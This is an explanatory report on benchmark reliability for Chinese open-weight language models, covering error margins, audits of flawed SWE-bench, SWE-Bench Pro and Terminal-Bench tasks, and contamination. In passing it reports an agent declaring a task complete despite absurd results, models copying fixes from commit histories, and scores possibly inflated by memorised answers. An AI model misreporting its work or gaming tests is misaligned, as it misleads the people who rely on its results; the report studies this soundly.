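# The reliability of benchmark results for Chinese open-weight language models, and the gaming of coding and agent leaderboards

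## What open-weight models and benchmark scores are

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface (API). Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. These companies release each new model with a table of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The scores are usually close to those of the best closed American models, but it is hard to tell from the table how close the models would be on tasks outside the benchmarks.

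The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026. Within days, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published the model's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and on the firm's own broader Intelligence Index. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a public benchmark of agentic tasks, in which a model works over many steps with tools such as a terminal or code editor before its result is graded. Kimi solved 67% of the tasks, more than any other model the firm had measured. On the Intelligence Index it scored 46, which was 12 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. The two results are consistent because Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up only a tenth of the index, but a reader who saw only the first would have a very different idea of the model from one who saw only the second.

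### The developers, and what they release

Moonshot is one of about half a dozen Chinese companies that appear often on the leaderboards. DeepSeek makes the V4 models, most recently V4.1 Flash. Z.ai makes GLM, now at version 5.3, and Alibaba makes Qwen. The phone maker Xiaomi has the MiMo series, Tencent has Hy4, and MiniMax has M2.7. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the top ten open-weight models on the index in April 2026 all came from companies based in China. American open-weight models include Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma.

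Users can "download, customize and run" an open-weight model on their own systems, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, but the model may not be fully open. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists the weights, a technical report and parts of Moonshot's infrastructure code in the release of K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, but not the training data. A tester with the weights can therefore rerun a benchmark but cannot search the training data for its questions. The licence may also carry conditions. Moonshot released K3 under its own licence, which allows commercial use "with restrictions", according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* page.

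A model's size can also keep outside testers from running it themselves. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 问舟 (2026) calculated that the files take up about 5.6 terabytes at the usual precision and 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Hardly anyone can run that at home, so many outside testers will keep using someone else's API even after the download is available.

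Developers also call models open-weight before releasing the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* used the label on launch day and promised the weights by 4 November. The company had done the same in July, when Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) promised weights by the 27th for a model announced on the 16th. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, objected that until the weights appear the word describes only an intention, and that nobody outside the company can check its numbers. The second objection goes too far, since Artificial Analysis had already tested the model through an API. Still, an API test measures whatever the company is serving that day, while downloaded weights stay the same from one test to the next. Artificial Analysis labelled the model both ways. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page listed it as a "Proprietary model", while its index announcement ranked it first among open-weight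 models and noted that the weights were not yet out. Moonshot kept its promise and posted the weights on 5 November, Beijing time.

### How a test turns into a score

Benchmarks used to consist of a question and an answer. Rogge and Jibbscript (2026) write in *Evaluating agents on the Hub* that each task is now a container (a sealed-off virtual computer) holding a whole project, and that a harness drives the model through tens or hundreds of tool calls. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and prompts and sets its time and token limits during the test.

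According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Kimi's 67% comes from a benchmark of 66 tasks in software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security. The firm ran the model in mini-swe-agent, a harness that offers little more than a command line, and capped each attempt at 500 steps. After each attempt, a grader ran the task's own tests in a separate container that the model couldn't reach. An attempt counted as a success only if every test passed, and as a failure if the grader ran out of time. The firm made three attempts at each task, 198 in all, and averaged the results, so a score of 67% means that about 133 attempts succeeded.

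That share is the pass rate, also called pass@1 because it measures how often a single attempt succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) presents two other measures alongside it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. The same model can score very differently on these measures. If it solves a task 60% of the time, its pass@3 is 94% and its pass^3 is 22%.

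Benchmarks also differ in how they grade answers. Coding benchmarks built from real software projects use tests to check whether a model's code change fixes an issue. They usually also include the human-written change that originally fixed it, called the reference patch or gold patch. Other benchmarks use a second language model as judge, and changing the judge can change the scores. Artificial Analysis and the company Surge AI both run a document-reading benchmark called GDP.pdf on the same tasks, but they use different judges and feed in the documents differently, and Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

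A leaderboard is a public ranking by benchmark score, and each entry is often a model paired with a harness. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Kimi K3 scores 7.1% in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 22.4% in OpenAI's harness, Codex. The harnesses may explain some of the gap, but the ranking doesn't show how much.

### What goes into a release table

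A self-reported score is one that the model's own developer measured and published. Release tables mix these scores with numbers from elsewhere. Franzen (2026) pointed out in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot's comparison for K3.1 Pro combined its own test results with externally reported ones, and that agent software and test conditions differed. The comparison was therefore not a controlled head-to-head trial.

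The developer chooses which benchmarks and rival models to include, which harness to use, how many attempts to allow, and what effort setting to use (how much reasoning a model does before it answers). It can also add its own tests. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on "Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon", up from 55.95% for K3. Outsiders cannot verify the improvement because the benchmark is internal to the company.

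The choice of benchmarks strongly affects the overall impression of a model.

When Moonshot launched K3, it reported results on 35 benchmarks: 12 agentic, 12 for vision, 8 for coding and 3 for reasoning and knowledge. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) noted that the list lacked, among other things, any test of long documents or serious mathematics. More than two-thirds of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, so winning 30 of 35 doesn't show that K3 is better overall than Claude Opus 4.8.

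All of this can happen without bad faith, and Moonshot does publish results where its models lose. Its K3.1 Pro table shows the model 30 points behind GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, and in the K3 announcement it conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

### Four questions about one number

People who argue over whether a score is "real" are often arguing about different things. They may disagree about whether others can reproduce it, whether it is free of contamination, whether it carries over to tasks the model has not seen, or whether it predicts useful work. Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the others.

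K3.1 Pro's reported scores are fairly reproducible. Moonshot reported 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, slightly less than the 67% that Artificial Analysis measured. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Moonshot reported 38.1% and Artificial Analysis measured 34%. But Moonshot's figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on that benchmark were also four or five points higher than Artificial Analysis's, which suggests a difference in set-up more than an attempt to favour its own model.

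Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark tasks or their answers. Rerunning the test will not reveal this, because a model that has memorised an answer will give it to every tester.

A developer can also train toward a test, using material chosen to resemble the benchmark without necessarily including its tasks. A search for copied questions would then find nothing, but the score could still overstate how well the model does on other tasks. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, mostly reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) across what Moonshot calls "hundreds of downstream domains". In Artificial Analysis' tests, which Franzen tabulated, that training raised the model's score from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but only from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Either a real gain in agent skills or training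 aimed at terminal tasks would produce that pattern. To distinguish between them, evaluators need tasks the developer could not have prepared for, so the makers of private tests withhold tasks or answers from the public and from model developers.

A skill that carries over to new benchmark tasks may still be of little use at work if the tasks are unlike the work. A project's maintainers might refuse to merge a code change that passes every test. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts at a benchmark cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

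### How much of a score is chance

A benchmark is a sample of tasks, and a different sample would have given a different score. If a model solves each task independently with probability p, the standard error of its pass rate over n tasks is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is the usual reference for applying this kind of statistics to language models.

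For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points, and the margin is about 3.5 points either way. Kimi's score of 67% on 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a standard error of 5.8 points and a margin of about 11, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 56% to 78%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 64% in the same evaluator's tests, a difference equivalent to two tasks. The margin for comparing the two models directly can be narrower than these figures suggest, because they faced the same tasks and an unusually hard set would lower both scores, but a difference of two tasks is still very little to base a ranking on.

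Setting n in the formula to 198, the number of attempts Artificial Analysis made, would cut the margin to 6.5 points, which is too small. Three attempts at one task give much less information about the model than single attempts at three different tasks, because a task that is too hard the first time is usually too hard the third time.

Milletarì and Kundu make this exact. Let ρ be the model's chance of success on a particular task. It varies from task to task, with variance τ². Within a task, each attempt is a weighted coin flip with variance ρ(1 − ρ). For M tasks with N attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

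(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M

where E stands for the average over tasks. More attempts shrink only the second term. The first depends on the number of tasks alone, and it stays put however often anyone reruns them. With one attempt per task the two terms add up to p(1 − p)/M, which is the simple formula again.

In practice the first term can be the larger. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) 

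describes eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 of the tasks every time and solved 10 every time, and only 35 went both ways. Variation within tasks came to 34% of the variance that the simple formula gives, by the estimate in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*. If the same split held for Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (a guess, since it is a far stronger model on different tasks), three attempts per task would bring the margin down from 11.3 points to 10.0. An unlimited number would leave it at 9.2.

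These margins apply to a reader who wants to predict how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. Someone who cares only about these 66 tasks can make the estimate as precise as they like by running more attempts, but a single run is not enough. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, with three models and two harnesses. The score from one pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

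The simple formula can also make the margin too small because it treats tasks as independent. Tasks in one benchmark often involve the same application or skills, so an agent that fails at one is more likely to fail at similar ones. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) reports that, for agents that operate ordinary computer software, intervals that ignore this dependence "dramatically understate uncertainty".

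## How coding benchmarks are built and what audits of their tasks found

The margins of error calculated so far account for chance in the choice of tasks and in each run. They assume that the grading is correct, meaning that a model passes a task if and only if it has solved it. But on several well-known coding benchmarks, the grading is wrong or unfair for a large minority of tasks. Much of the problem stems from where the tasks come from.

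### From a GitHub issue to a graded task

Two of the most widely quoted coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, follow a method that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SWE-bench*. The method starts with GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. Users of a project post "issues" to report bugs or ask for features. A programmer who resolves an issue submits the new code as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they are satisfied. Good pull requests also contain tests, small programs that run the code and check the result.

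A merged pull request therefore contains everything needed for a benchmark task. The issue is the problem to solve, and the starting point is the repository (the project's full set of files) as it stood just before the fix. The programmer's code change is the reference solution, or reference patch, and the tests are used to check submitted solutions.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests on the code with and without the fix, and discarded pull requests in which no test went from failing to passing or that caused installation or runtime errors. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every 40 pull requests collected.

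The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the repository, which averages 438,000 lines. It must work out which lines to change and submit a patch without seeing the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. The regression tests passed both before and after the human fix, so a failure means the patch broke something else. A single failure in either group fails the task. Claude 2, the best model in the 2023 paper, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

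Building a benchmark this way takes less effort because nobody has to write new tasks, and the tasks come from real work. But the programmers wrote the tests to check their own changes, not to grade other people's solutions. The issue may also lack details that the programmer and the maintainers settled later in discussion. In about 60% of SWE-bench tasks, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the model has fixed the issue.

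### From 1,699 problems to 500

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a flawed task taken from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that one function ignored a setting called `copy`, but the issue doesn't make clear whether this was a bug or intended. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, and the test checks that the function now gives a warning with the exact wording they agreed on, including the version numbers. A model that has read only the issue has almost no chance of matching that wording.

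To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team and had 93 developers who knew Python review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench problems. Three developers scored each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and on how likely its fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution, with higher scores being worse. OpenAI dropped any problem that received a 2 or a 3 on either question from even one developer. By this strict rule, 38.3% of the problems had descriptions that were too vague, and 61.1% had tests that were too likely to reject valid solutions. Together with other faults, this removed 68.3% of the problems and left about 540. To choose the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and drew the rest at random.

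The best score for GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the filtered one. Part of the increase may have come from the filtered tasks being easier, but the pass rate also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. The new set still leaned toward short tasks. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced developer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour.

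The review was also one-sided. Both scored questions were about unfairly hard tasks, and a reviewer who noticed that a test was too easy to pass could only mention it in a free-text box.

The SWE-bench website has two rankings for Verified. The full leaderboard includes all kinds of systems, some of which make several attempts and review them before submitting one. The "bash only" ranking is better for comparing models because it runs them all in the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent. Even in that ranking, results from different major versions of the harness may not be comparable, according to the site.

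### SWE-Bench Pro

By 2025 many of Verified's tasks looked too simple, and all of them had been on the public internet for years. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), at the data company Scale AI, built *SWE-Bench Pro* to address both problems. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects. Scale withholds another 858 tasks, from 12 similar projects, to check later whether models have become too well adapted to the public ones. The last 276 come from private code that Scale bought from 18 start-ups, and for these it publishes scores but not the code.

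For the public part, Scale chose projects with "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues argue that this creates a legal barrier to using the code in commercial training. The licences deter only developers who respect them, and anyone can download the tasks for free.

The tasks are bigger than those in the older benchmarks. The average reference patch changes 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files for the original SWE-bench. Deng and colleagues counted 161 tasks, out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, that need a change of only one or two lines.

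Scale also tried to fix the mismatch between descriptions and tests. Its staff rewrote each description and added a list of requirements based on what the tests check. If the tests call a new function or class by name, the staff gave the model that name. One task is to make Google Books a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue, and its requirements include writing a function called `stage_from_google_books` in a particular file.

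In runs with a $2 cost limit, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to correct solutions that fail tests written for a different design. That is probably part of the reason, but a detailed list of requirements also makes the task easier because some of the planning is already done. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a rival benchmark, reprints the Open Library task, whose instructions run to 6,008 characters, as an example of over-specification. A benchmark of this type must either give the model less information, which fails more good solutions, or give it more than programmers usually get from their colleagues.

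### Terminal-Bench

Volunteers and researchers write Terminal-Bench's tasks by hand. The project, led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute, released the first 80 in May 2025. According to its launch announcement, each task consists of a container with the necessary files and programs, an instruction in plain English, a set of tests, and a human-checked solution, which proves that the task is possible.

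One task is a standard laboratory analysis in which the agent must fit curves to two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of scattered light. The file gives wavelengths, but the peaks' positions are usually given in wavenumbers, a different unit. In the launch announcement's example, an agent looked for the peaks in the wrong place, got absurd results such as negative heights, and reported the task complete.

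The tests check only the container's final state, not the commands the agent used to reach it, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. This allows more approaches than a test that imports a function by name. But each task has a time limit, and some need the internet, so an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to its skill. One early task was to download a YouTube video. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) reports that YouTube kept changing its bot defences, so a solution that worked one day might not work the next.

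They dropped that task from version 2.0, which came out in November 2025 with 89 tasks. They say that people and language models both put substantial work into checking each task.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the tasks and picked out 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these tasks independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

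OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws, even though all had passed the 2024 review. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that the description did not mention. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for functions outside the description. A further 5.1% had other problems.

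A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, shows how a narrow test works. Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. Python programmers can add type hints to their code, such as `a: str`, which marks `a` as text. A user complained that pyreverse ignored these hints and asked for the types to appear in the diagram.

The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the new test file imports `get_annotation` from Pylint's code. Suppose a model makes pyreverse read the hints correctly and draw the right diagram, but names its own helper `read_hint` or doesn't use one. The import fails and Python stops with an error before running any of the file's tests, so the model fails the task even though its diagram is correct.

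Wide tests often come from pull requests that fixed several issues at once. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues with the function `nthroot_mod` and included tests for all three, but the benchmark's task description covers only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

### A ceiling of about 84%

The percentages in the audit correspond to 49 narrow tasks, 26 wide ones and 7 others, or 82 in all. That is 16.4% of the full 500. If a model can pass those 82 tasks only by luck or inside knowledge, and the other 418 are all solvable, the best score that skill alone can earn is

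418/500 = 83.6%

This figure depends on assumptions that could make it too high or too low. One is that the 362 tasks outside the audit are sound. Most of them probably are solvable, since o3 solved them consistently, but o3 may have passed a few only because it knew the answers from training, and each of those would lower the ceiling.

It also treats the flawed tasks as impossible, which is too strong. OpenAI calls them "extremely difficult or impossible", and o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 runs. A good programmer can sometimes guess an unstated name from the naming conventions in the surrounding code, and every task that a model can pass this way raises the ceiling on scores.

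The reviewers may have been too harsh. Epoch AI is a research group that runs the benchmark itself. Its page *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed" but cites an earlier estimate that only 5 to 10% of the tasks contain errors, which would put the ceiling on scores between 90% and 95%.

When OpenAI published its audit, the best score was below 83.6%, the share of tasks its reviewers considered sound. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0%, as van Weelie (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On the full 500 tasks, that would be 475 passes. Even if Fable 5 solved all 418 sound tasks, it would have had to pass at least 57 (70%) of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers judged flawed.

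Either the reviewers were wrong about many of those tasks, or the model is very good at guessing what a test will look for, or it had seen the answers. OpenAI had reason to suspect that its own models had seen them, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The company's probes of several models' memory, covered in a later section, also suggested this. The score alone isn't enough to determine how much each explanation contributes. A result above 84% therefore doesn't prove cheating, but the last ten points or so are weak evidence of which model is the better programmer.

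### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026 and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks.

The audit began with an automated filter that checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish missing requirements from ones a careful programmer could have worked out. An OpenAI researcher made the final decisions, labelling 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 of them broken, or 34.1% of the public set. OpenAI's final estimate was that about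 30% of the tasks were broken.

Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had picked out. If any of the other 445 are broken, the true share is higher.

The faults included overly strict tests and hidden requirements, which OpenAI had called narrow and wide tests in its earlier audit. Some tasks had misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one from Open Library in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test checks for two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Other tasks had tests that covered too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

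OpenAI also noted that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting point exaggerates the rise, because the 23.3% in Deng and colleagues' paper is GPT-5's score at medium effort with the $2 cost limit. Without the limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6% in the same paper. Measured from that score, the gain is 37 points instead of 57, which is still very large.

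The 80.3% was Claude Fable 5's score, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. That score is hard to reconcile with the audit. The 9.4% of tasks with lenient tests are easier to pass, so they don't limit how high a model can score. But if the other tasks that the engineers judged broken were impossible, no model could score above about 75%. Fable 5 must therefore have passed at least 36 of those tasks. As with Verified, guessing, inside knowledge and overly strict reviewers could each account for some of them.

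OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro five months after making it, and this time named no replacement. It asked instead for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

### Tests that let wrong answers pass

OpenAI's audit of Verified looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed. This helps find tests that reject correct solutions but is poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong ones, because a model can pass those tasks with wrong solutions, which keeps them out of the audit. A reader who knew only that audit might conclude that scores on Verified are too low.

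*UTBoost* (2025) added test cases to SWE-bench tasks and rechecked patches that had passed the original tests. Of 584 such patches from SWE-bench Verified, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. The average leaderboard score fell by only 0.7 points, because UTBoost had found gaps in the tests of just 10 of the 500 tasks.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) built stricter tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in Verified, and the average score of the leading agents fell by 14.56 points. The agent TRAE, which had ranked first with 78.8%, dropped to fifth. If the new tests are fair, lenient grading raises a typical score on Verified by about as much as the flawed tasks in OpenAI's audit lower it. But stricter tests can also reject good solutions, as the original tests did, so some of the 14.56-point drop may come from new errors.

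SWE-Bench Pro also has tests that are too lenient. The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, in which Claude did much of the reading. Lenient tests were among the most common problems. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both of its tests supply an email address, so a solution that still requires one could pass.

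The post also describes a test that requires a wrong answer. A program called Flipt had a bug that made its "is not one of" check behave like its "is one of" check. The maintainers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark's tests date from before the fix. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and it accepts only "false" even though the correct answer is "true".

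The post gives leniency more weight than OpenAI's audit does. This may be partly because the post used a random sample, which includes tasks that models pass easily, while OpenAI's reviewers saw only tasks selected by a filter.

### The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re describe checking Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automated tests and a language model as judge. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, or 31%. The Terminal-Bench team released a corrected version, 2.1, in May 2026.

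The Terminal-Bench (2026) release notes sort the defects into three groups. Nine tasks depended on something on the internet that had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight gave the agent too little time, memory or computing power for at least one valid approach, and in some cases even the official human solution could not finish reliably. The rest had instructions that did not match the tests. For example, the `query-optimize` task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests were for a different dialect, Spark SQL.

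Most scores rose after the repair. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists results before and after the repair for 14 combinations of model and harness. The average gain is 4.8 points, but the changes vary widely, and two scores fell by less than a point. The table shows some of the results, with each combination's rank among the 14.

| Model and harness | Score on 2.0 | Score on 2.1 | Place on 2.0 | Place on 2.1 |
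|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 76.0% | 77.3% | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI | 73.3% | 79.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 63.8% | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 58.0% | 70.1% | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI | 47.4% | 56.9% | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini in Terminus 2 | 37.8% | 36.9% | 14 | 14 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points, when run in Claude Code. The same model gained only 0.9 points in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own simple harness, so the defects had not affected every harness equally. For comparison, the top ten entries on the version 2.0 leaderboard are within 7.4 points of each other.

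Every task in version 2.1 has been solved by at least one agent, which suggests that the repair removed the impossible ones. This is weaker evidence that it fixed the tests that were too easy to pass. The defect counts apply only to version 2.0, not to Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%.

### Levels and ranks

Buchanan and colleagues compared the rankings of 19 agents before and after the repair and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. This suggests that flawed tasks distort models' scores much more than their ranking.

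A little algebra shows when to expect this. Let f be the share of flawed tasks in a benchmark. Let q be a model's pass rate on the sound tasks, and m its pass rate on the flawed ones. Its score is then

(1 − f)q + fm

If no model can solve the flawed tasks, they reduce every model's score by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. If 16.4% of tasks are flawed, the figure from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a true gap of 10 points between two models appears as 8.4 points.

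The ranking can change when m differs between models. Suppose one model solves 85% of the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones, for a score of 71%. Another solves only 80% of the sound tasks but passes half of the flawed ones because it has memorized the original fixes, so it scores 75% and ranks higher. Lenient tests can have a similar effect by giving a model that often submits incomplete solutions the same credit as one that submits complete solutions.

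This may be why the stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* changed the ranking on Verified (rank correlation 0.82) more than the repair changed the ranking on Terminal-Bench. The agents compared on Verified were also close together at the top of the leaderboard, where a small change in scores is enough to make two agents swap places.

A high correlation across a wide range of scores can hide changes in ranking. Snorkel AI's 14 combinations scored from 38% to 76% on version 2.0, and their rankings before and after the repair had a correlation of 0.91. Yet first and second place swapped, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code moved from seventh to fourth. A reader can be fairly confident that an agent scoring 76% is better at these tasks than one scoring 38%, but flaws in the tasks alone could explain a new open-weight model's lead of two or three points over a closed one.

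The flaws in these tasks don't favour one country's models by design. A test that imports `get_annotation` will fail a patch from Qwen and a patch from GPT for the same reason. The audits can't show whether Chinese developers gain more from flawed tasks than American developers do, because OpenAI chose which Verified tasks to audit by looking at its own model's failures, and all 14 combinations in Snorkel AI's comparison use American models.

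### Who checks the tests

OpenAI has a stake in the benchmarks it audits, because it also competes on them. When it withdrew support for SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on that benchmark. In Artificial Analysis's coding index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI published its audit the following month.

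OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting the benchmark, but it also had to take back its own advice, and in the case of Verified it was criticising a benchmark it had helped create. The LessWrong post had described serious faults in SWE-Bench Pro months earlier. A commenter there who checked the whole set estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, which is lower than OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks but still high.

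Developers can also improve a benchmark they compete on. Many of the fixes in Terminal-Bench 2.1 began as user reports, and the benchmark's team gives the most credit to Z.ai, a Chinese company. Z.ai had produced its own corrected version of the benchmark, and its work contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs. It also had an interest in the results because its model GLM-5.1 is on the leaderboard. The team published a breakdown of every change, so anyone can check whether the repairs were fair.

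OpenAI published its reviewers' scores when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that it did not publish a label for each task in either of its 2026 audits. He argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including the results of task reviews and a second score on only the cleaner tasks. With OpenAI's labels, outsiders could calculate that second score for any model whose task-by-task results are available. They could also check whether a particular developer's models, Chinese or American, pass an unusual number of the tasks that should be nearly impossible.

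## Evidence that models were trained on or toward the tests

Strong models, Chinese and American alike, pass many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers judged nearly impossible. The testing firm Vals AI has archived the benchmark, and on its leaderboard of 1 September 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2% and Kimi K3 93.4%. By the same calculation as for Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro must have passed at least 64 of the 82 flawed tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at least 63 and Kimi K3 at least 49. One possible reason is that the models had seen the answers.

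A model can be trained on test items by accident. Developers train models on huge collections of public code and web pages, which include the projects used in SWE-bench and their bug fixes. A developer could also deliberately add test items to the training data to raise the score, or train toward the test by using tasks that resemble the test items.

Most people would call only the deliberate use of test items cheating, but deliberate use is hard to identify from the outside. A model that recites a benchmark's answer has probably seen it, but that doesn't show whether anyone intended it to. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) adds that claims of contamination often confuse exposure in training with an agent finding the answer during the test, which the next section covers.

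### Making training tasks from GitHub

Chinese developers describe their training methods in some detail. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes the training data for a family of coding models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. The team divided the histories of software projects into triplets, each containing the code at one moment, the code at a later moment, and the patch that turns the first into the second. It chose starting points between 40% and 80% of the way through each project's history, because early code is unstable and late changes tend to be fragmentary.

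The team then added records of agents at work, including their commands, error messages and test results. In the last stage, the model worked on real software tasks in sandboxes, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when the project's tests passed. Other language models generated much of the fine-tuning material, and the report lists "terminal benchmarking" and "repository-scale engineering" among its subjects.

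DeepSeek's 2025 technical report for V3.2 describes a process even closer to SWE-bench's. DeepSeek mined millions of pairs of issues and pull requests from GitHub, then filtered them by almost the same rule that Jimenez and colleagues used to build the benchmark. This produced tens of thousands of training tasks, compared with 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

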